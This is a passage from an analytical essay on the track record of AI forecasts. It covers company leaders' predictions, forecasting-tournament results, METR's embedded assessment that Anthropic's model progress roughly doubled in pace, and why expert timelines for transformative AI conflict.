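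This forecast described the system it predicted, unlike most forecasts of AGI. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and factory machinery through digital connections.

Some of this forecast has come true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as Nobel-level work in mathematics by anyone's standard, though "most disciplines" is a much wider requirement. Long independent work is harder to judge. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that would have astonished most people in March 2025, but a system that fully matched the description would presumably lead a larger share of its developer's research.

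Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) calls Anthropic the only AI company with official AGI timelines, and doubts that AGI will arrive by that date. A month earlier, Redwood Research had worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake if the forecast failed. The forecast looks considerably less wild now than it did in late 2025. Anthropic didn't say who would judge the forecast or what tests they would use, so the verdict early next year might depend on how strict the judge is.

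#### OpenAI's intern

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. This was a claim about what the company knew, and he gave no date for building AGI. The claim could turn out false if OpenAI needed an idea it didn't yet have, but outsiders might never learn of that. He also wrote that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. By the end of that year, agents had barely done so in OpenAI's own research department. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that at the start of 2026 the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day.

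Altman's next prediction turned out better. In October 2025 he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by then, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

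OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring. In its data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. But a human intern needs supervision too, and the definition allows for it, so OpenAI seems to have met the goal fairly. The prediction is good evidence that OpenAI can tell what it will manage to build within eleven months. It is weaker evidence of foresight about anything else, because Altman called the goal part of the "core thrust" of the company's research. The researcher due in March 2028 is a harder test because it should be able to set its own research questions, and in August high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did.

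#### Musk's moving date

In April 2024, Musk said AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years, probably in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of the year and no later than 2027. Twenty-one months after his first forecast, he still put it one to two years away. A slipped date doesn't always indicate bad forecasting, but repeated misses count against a forecaster who says something will "probably" happen next year. Musk also runs an AI company, and his access to its unreleased models evidently didn't prevent the first miss.

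### What outsiders expected in 2022

The best-documented outside forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, gave probabilities, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

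Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result. Three of the questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
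| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both forecasts were poor, though the experts' was better by log₂(8.6/2.3), or about 1.9 bits. A single mistake about the pace of language models would have spoiled all four forecasts, so the results are not independent failures.

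The table suggests that people closer to AI foresaw more, but this may be due as much to enthusiasm for their subject as to knowledge of it. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

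Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

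The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. The evidence is thin, because there were only 38 questions, on several subjects, and the long-term estimates were of catastrophe rather than of dates for superintelligence.

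More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The criterion is odd but usable because it names a person who will decide.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts who forecast AI progress repeatedly, so that it can track how their views change. The panel began work in 2025. Many of its questions run to 2030 or beyond, so it will be some time before anyone can judge its accuracy on those.

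### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular, that models would do better by reasoning through problems step by step in text, and that developers would use much more computing power to run models as well as to train them. He also correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million and sweeping American restrictions on exports of AI chips.

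He got other things wrong, including one advance that he predicted too late. In his story, AI first plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at the level of strong human players in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to have divided the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but the internet isn't nearly that divided.

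Kokotajlo's scenario is hard to score because he didn't attach a probability to each event, so readers can emphasize the hits or the misses depending on how sympathetic they are. It is also famous because it did well, while other people's wrong predictions from 2021 have been forgotten. Still, his correct predictions were specific and few people shared them at the time, so luck is an unsatisfying explanation. The superforecasters made their forecasts a year later, with more evidence, and still gave much too little probability to what AI would achieve.

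He made this forecast, the best long-range one here, as an outsider without access to any company's unreleased models. Researchers had already published scaling laws for language models, and he took seriously what would follow if those laws continued to hold.

### Too early on AGI, too late on benchmarks

Company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early, and the tournament's forecasters predicted them too late, partly because they were forecasting different things. The leaders were furthest off on broad claims, such as AI smarter than any human, which stay false until the last important weakness disappears. The forecasters' worst misses were on exams with right answers. Companies can train models directly on that kind of problem, so scores can rise very quickly once a method works. Someone could consistently have expected Olympiad gold by 2025 and no AGI by 2026, and would have been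 right about both.

Insiders and outsiders didn't answer the same question on the same day in any of these records. The tournament's participants weren't asked to predict the share of Anthropic's code that Claude would write, and Amodei didn't give a probability for the Mathematical Olympiad. Comparing their errors therefore can't show how much private information helps. An outsider asked in March 2025 might also have given too early a date for the code.

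How far ahead people forecast also affects their accuracy, but the record is too small to say how much, particularly as the forecasters chose their own questions. Altman's eleven-month goal was met on time, but Amodei's forecast for the next few months came true a year late. Simon's ten-year prediction about chess also came true, but took four times as long as he expected.

Almost no long-range forecasts by company insiders have come due, mainly because the companies are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A ten-year forecast made by an Anthropic employee on the company's first day would not come due until 2031. Forecasters also tend to replace a forecast long before its date, as the AI Futures Project has done several times, which makes it unclear which version to score.

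The lack of results makes it harder for forecasters to improve. Armstrong and Sotala cite research finding that experts do best at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning, but someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI may wait thirty years and gets to do it only once. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions, which would at least give forecasters something to learn from. Redwood Research likewise wants companies to publish predictions for the next three to twelve months, such as which software tasks AI will complete unaided. It worries that public scoring will discourage chief executives from predicting anything, so it also promises to praise those who publish predictions.

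The pattern of error in AGI forecasts could also reverse suddenly. Every predicted date that has passed so far was too early, so only the optimists have been proved wrong. If AGI arrived in 2029, everyone who had confidently predicted 2045 or 2060 would have been wrong in the other direction.

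## What outsiders learned when shown Anthropic's internal data

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders from METR judged how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, first from public information and then from the company's internal data. They had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. METR reasoned that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. After eleven weeks inside the company, most of the staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their change of mind is probably the best available test of what private information adds, although it comes from one small team at one company.

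### Eleven weeks inside

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used in training, headcounts, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model. The two employees whom METR considered best informed about measuring the acceleration met the team often and did some of the analysis. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes METR as saying that the company shared more than the two sides had planned.

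Anthropic withheld a few items from the team as too sensitive and ruled some topics out of the interviews. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

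In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could tell readers only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. The report METR submitted was about 100 pages long, and the public version was much shorter.

### About twice as fast

METR's main estimate is that, on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal), Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026 at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and it is less sure what this means for vaguer work.

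The best public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates under other methods ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

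When METR fitted the trend to all developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

The last column of this table gives the time needed for progress that would have taken two years at the old rate.

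| Estimate | Acceleration | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 | 22 months |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Anthropic's own published figure, without its newest models | 1.7 | 14 months |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Highest, under other ways of analysing the scores | 2.9 | 8 months |

The middle row comes from the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had already published. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. So the unpublished scores raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which shortens the time needed by about a month and a half. That is a small change, and the choice of method affects the estimate far more.

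After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. AI mostly assisted people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

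METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no clear bottleneck. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as more detailed information came in, even though it could question the people who had produced the data. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put the evidence together.

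### Other explanations for the same curve

The scores have more than one possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when their scores on the ordinary capabilities index began rising about twice as fast as the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got its large gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed the 2024 speedup to AI doing research, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

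This is a serious objection, and METR partly concedes it, saying that other causes mattered in late 2025. If a new training method raised the pace once, the scores should continue along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the line should keep getting steeper. METR lists evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, though the public can't see most of it.

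Another user of the same forum, dprkay (2026), had an AI redraw METR's graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*). A sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, but says the whole pattern might be noise because the error bars are very large.

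Hiring is another, more ordinary possible explanation. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third, identified only as L, favoured an interpretation that readers can't judge because the published text replaces it with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

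In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised similar evidence, a staff survey, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR has reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In a trial it published in 2025, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

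This result can't fully account for a figure like 12. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it had taken about 80. They had overrated AI by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrated it by the same factor, they would still be about eight times as productive with it.

The trial is also out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI accelerates software developers. By then many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so some didn't take part and others left out the tasks where AI would have helped them most. This probably made the measured gain too small, and a fair comparison gets harder to run as the tools improve.

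Even perfectly accurate answers would not translate into a twelvefold pace of progress. Researchers have to wait for experiments, and an experiment takes as long on the same chips whoever designed it. Ten times as many ideas don't bring ten times the progress either if the best ones came first. A simple formula shows how much these limits could matter:

pace of progress = constant × (research labour)^0.3 × (computing for experiments)^0.7

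The exponents are invented. With these values, staff who do 12 times as much work on the same number of chips speed up progress by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. The Slack polls and METR's doubling could therefore both be roughly right.

The formula also implies that a modest-sounding acceleration can require a very large rise in staff productivity. To speed up overall progress 1.7 times through labour alone, the staff would have to become nearly six times as productive. Lifland and colleagues stress this difference because readers easily take "1.7 times" to mean that each employee gets 70% more done.

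Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity without relying on self-reports. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. On those assumptions, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption about the code is doubtful, because code that takes little effort to write tends to be longer. Even doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by only 23% with the invented exponents.

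### Computing for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli has argued that much of the speed-up may come from the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. METR's confident statement about compute does not rule this out, because it concerns training compute. A company can keep its training compute on the old trend and still buy many more chips for experiments.

Computing has the larger exponent in the formula above. If experiments got 2.7 times as much computing as under the old trend, the pace of progress would double even if AI had made nobody more productive. With 1.6 times as much, the added computing would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4, and AI would have to contribute only another factor of about 1.4 to double the pace.

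METR considered computing power for experiments a possible bottleneck, so its guess of 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain, presumably allows for it. Readers can't check how, because the published findings don't separate the effects of more chips, more staff and better AI. These causes also affect each other. Thousands of agents proposing experiments are of little use without chips to run the experiments, and a company with good agents has a reason to buy more chips.

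Tadepalli's point matters for predicting the acceleration as well as explaining it. An acceleration from chips lasts only as long as the company can keep increasing its chip supply faster than before. That takes money, factories and electricity, all of which outsiders can track fairly well. An acceleration from AI might reinforce itself, and would be much harder to see from outside.

### Two versions of the August report

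METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

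The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.4. METR thought "roughly two" would have told people more. Anthropic's public wording erred toward understating AI's progress, though company insiders are often suspected of exaggerating it.

Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the main report and Anthropic's rules that the company seemed to have passed the level the rules call "dramatic acceleration".

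### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

METR's assessment had its clearest effect on the AI Futures Project, which had moved its forecast dates back and forth for a year and a half. It also changed the milestones it was forecasting, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

| When | What the group published |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario, *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 |
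| December 2025 | A model with central dates of May 2031 for largely autonomous software development and July 2034 for superintelligence |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, who expects AI soonest, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Every author of the update thinks an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

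The last change took less than three months, and the forecasters call METR's report the biggest reason for it. They calculated that if the pace had doubled and 80% of the doubling was due to AI, then AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the causes multiply, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a factor that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

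They then estimated in several ways when an SAR would arrive. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, as does extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. An estimate based on the productivity staff reported gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because all of these draw heavily on Anthropic's data, and an error in that data could shift several of the dates at once.

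The group also went back to its own model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an SAR is February 2027. But this method discards more than 24 of every 25 runs, even from Kokotajlo's version, so the result depends on the few that remain. Those runs reached 1.7 through an unusual combination of assumptions, and they may not predict what happens next if the real acceleration had other causes. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

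A result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose a reader accepts the model's 4% chance of an acceleration this large. Suppose also that METR would report one with probability 0.7 if it were real and, because the data are so noisy, 0.1 if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the report should raise the reader's estimate to about 23%. If the probability of a false report were only 0.02, the estimate would rise to 59%. The team changed its forecasts about as much as the lower error rate would justify, so either it trusts METR a great deal or it never fully believed its model. It had some reason for both, since it had seen the internal data and the model was only one input to its forecasts.

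### Whether outsiders should have known already

Mowshowitz, who thinks outsiders should have believed the companies' own warnings, made only small changes to his forecast. The figures support his view. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, but about six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated it at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

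The public models' scores were much less clear. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at those could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace afterwards. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, thinks the acceleration shows up only when the internal models are included. An outsider who relied on public benchmarks therefore lacked data rather than sound reasoning, and the alternative was to take the company's word.

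Believing everything Anthropic said would also have misled outsiders, in both directions. In the autumn of 2025 Amodei had told people that AI already wrote 90% of Anthropic's code when the figure was far lower. In August 2026 the company's public report made the acceleration sound smaller than its private estimate. Mowshowitz is right that outsiders should have given the warnings more weight, particularly once several companies were making them. But they could not have known which figures to believe, and even METR's staff, whose job is to follow these companies, were surprised.

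The private data seem to have added little to the estimate of the pace but to have made people much more willing to act on it. Much of the AI Futures Project's revision came from the claim that AI was causing the acceleration, which no public benchmark could have established.

### The missing evidence

That claim is also the hardest for readers to check. METR published enough index scores for dprkay to refit the curve independently, but it could not publish its key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

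Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the day of publication, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also called the material commercially sensitive and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed.

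His argument is strongest for methods. If one unpublished technique explains part of the acceleration, describing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. The argument is weaker for quantities. If Anthropic disclosed how much its algorithms had improved in a year, rivals would learn that such progress was possible, but not how to achieve it, and they already know that Anthropic is moving quickly. It is also awkward that Anthropic was deciding what the public could read two weeks before selling shares, and nobody outside can tell whether the missing figures would have pleased or frightened investors.

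Anthropic can keep the evidence from competitors and still share it with others. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full report, and backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. A second group of evaluators could also study the same evidence under the same confidentiality and report whether they also reach about 80%. Their agreement would be worth much more than another reading of the published version, because METR's team worked closely with Anthropic's analysts and may have picked up their assumptions.

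METR discloses an incentive problem of its own. It needs the companies' goodwill to get access again, and criticising their redactions could jeopardise that. The newer agreement on employee-level access should help a little. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, it lets METR publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval and with only limited redactions.

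## Why expert forecasts of transformative AI conflict

People who accept the same evidence about Anthropic still disagree about what will happen next. METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. Tadepalli published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their forecasts too quickly.

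Forecasts of transformative AI can conflict even when experts don't disagree about AI, because the forecasters are predicting the dates of different events or because journalists and survey designers disagree about who counts as an expert. Experts also disagree about AI itself, since they give weight to different evidence and have different beliefs about whether AI research will speed itself up or run into bottlenecks.

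### Which event they are dating

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, separates three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely in products and workplaces. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists typically forecast when the system will exist, while economists forecast its effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

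Nobody knows how long the gaps between these events will be. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help people adopt it, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will recur. The gaps matter most for transformative AI, because it is defined by its effect on society. Someone who expects the system in 2029 and allows fifteen years for hospitals, courts and factories to adapt to it would date transformative AI to 2044.

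On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasting websites need questions that somebody can settle, so they replace "AGI" with specific tests, and passing these is usually easier than achieving what most people mean by AGI. This probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from surveys.

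### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. In early 2026 this was still the most recent large survey of AI researchers.

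One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were asked about feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so one would expect the two groups to give similar dates.

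The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of their doing every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. The same team had also found a gap between the two dates in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
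|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the manual skill surgery requires may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold back science. Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or ignored the instruction about adoption. The last mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

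A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. The others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or some larger number of years. For machines doing every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

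A single date from a survey is hard to interpret without the question that produced it. Changes in the answers to one unchanged question are more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, which is hard to explain by wording. Even then, the researchers were too cautious about some abilities. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three.

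### The newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert predicted AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a large effect, but well short of what most people mean by superintelligence.

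The experts disagreed widely, which the median does not show. When the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year after the institute published these figures. The lowest quarter had thought an AI solution unlikely even within fifteen years, though events given a 30% chance should sometimes happen.

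Wording caused problems even for this carefully designed panel. A reader's comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its first report after a mistake about one question. The question asked panellists to predict how other people would later judge progress, not how likely that progress was. A panellist might expect 30% of the judges to call progress "rapid" in 2030, yet think there is almost no chance that most of them will. Reporting her answer as a 30% chance of rapid progress would badly misstate her opinion.

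More recent rounds cover reasons as well as dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a round on the possibility that AI might speed up its own development, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* introduces one on AGI dates and the factors that would enable or block AGI. This improves on the 2023 survey because two people who both answer "2035" may agree about very little, if one expects slow progress everywhere and the other expects a long wait followed by very rapid progress.

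### Whose expertise is relevant

The choice of experts can change a survey's result as much as the wording can. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examines a 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that people often cited as the opinion of AI experts. Of its 170 respondents, 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The conference group was also the most likely to reply. People who had chosen to work on AGI therefore made up 42% of the sample, a far larger share than in the field as a whole, where most research then aimed at much narrower goals.

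Machine-learning researchers know which results came easily and which approaches keep failing. But they are experts in AI, not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own respondents. Many have never worked with experiments as large as those at the leading companies, and researchers have no special knowledge of how quickly organizations such as hospitals buy software.

Economists study how earlier technologies spread and how one scarce input can hold back everything else. They may overlook that AI might do research itself, whereas earlier technologies helped people do it. One speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* expects a forecast of 10% yearly economic growth by 2035 to seem insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

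Trained forecasters are good at starting from how often similar things have happened and at avoiding exaggerated predictions. They do best on questions that resolve within a year or two. They know less about the technology than subject experts do, and in the 2022 tournament this made them slower to foresee what language models would soon be able to do. Company staff have access to unreleased models and know why the pace of progress has changed, but much of their knowledge concerns one company, and readers have to take their motives into account.

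Comparing these groups fairly requires surveying them together. Forecasting Research Institute (2026) did this for the economic effects of AI, with 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so the answers predate most of the unexpected developments of 2026.

None of the four groups seems to have the right expertise for the whole question. Forecasting transformative AI requires the researchers' knowledge to estimate when the system will arrive and the economists' knowledge to estimate what follows, but the two groups seldom work on a forecast together. Wilbin, summarising an interview with Ajeya Cotra, reports that experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about AI's impact, and that each side has an explanation for why the other is systematically wrong. These explanations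 may be true, but they also let each side avoid answering the other's arguments.

Differences in profession can't fully explain why forecasts conflict. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### One trend, three dates

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, shows how this happens. Williams says that for certain software tasks, at a 50% success rate, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's horizon is 16 hours and that replacing human programmers would take a horizon of 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon would then have to double seven times.

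| How the forecaster extends the trend | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 7 months, as since 2019 | 49 months |
| A doubling every 3.5 months, as since 2024 | About 25 months |
| 3.5 months for the next doubling, then 10% less for each one after it | About 18 months |

The longest estimate is more than two and a half times the shortest, although all three forecasters have read the same chart. The forecaster in the bottom row thinks the trend will keep bending upwards. She may be right, because a worker who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes some new skill. But the bend since 2024 may instead have been a one-time gain from reasoning models.

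Lifland and colleagues found that people disagree strongly about this bend, and looked for other evidence. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies, and they also use the companies' revenue. An economist would probably trust revenue more than a time horizon, since customers pay for what works. But the speed-up figures come from inside the companies, so forecasters who switch to them depend more on private data.

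### The intelligence explosion

The biggest disagreements concern what happens after AI can do AI research. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion depends on another premise about how quickly improvements get harder. If each machine is twice as good at research as the last but faces a step four times as hard, each step takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows even though machines are designing machines.

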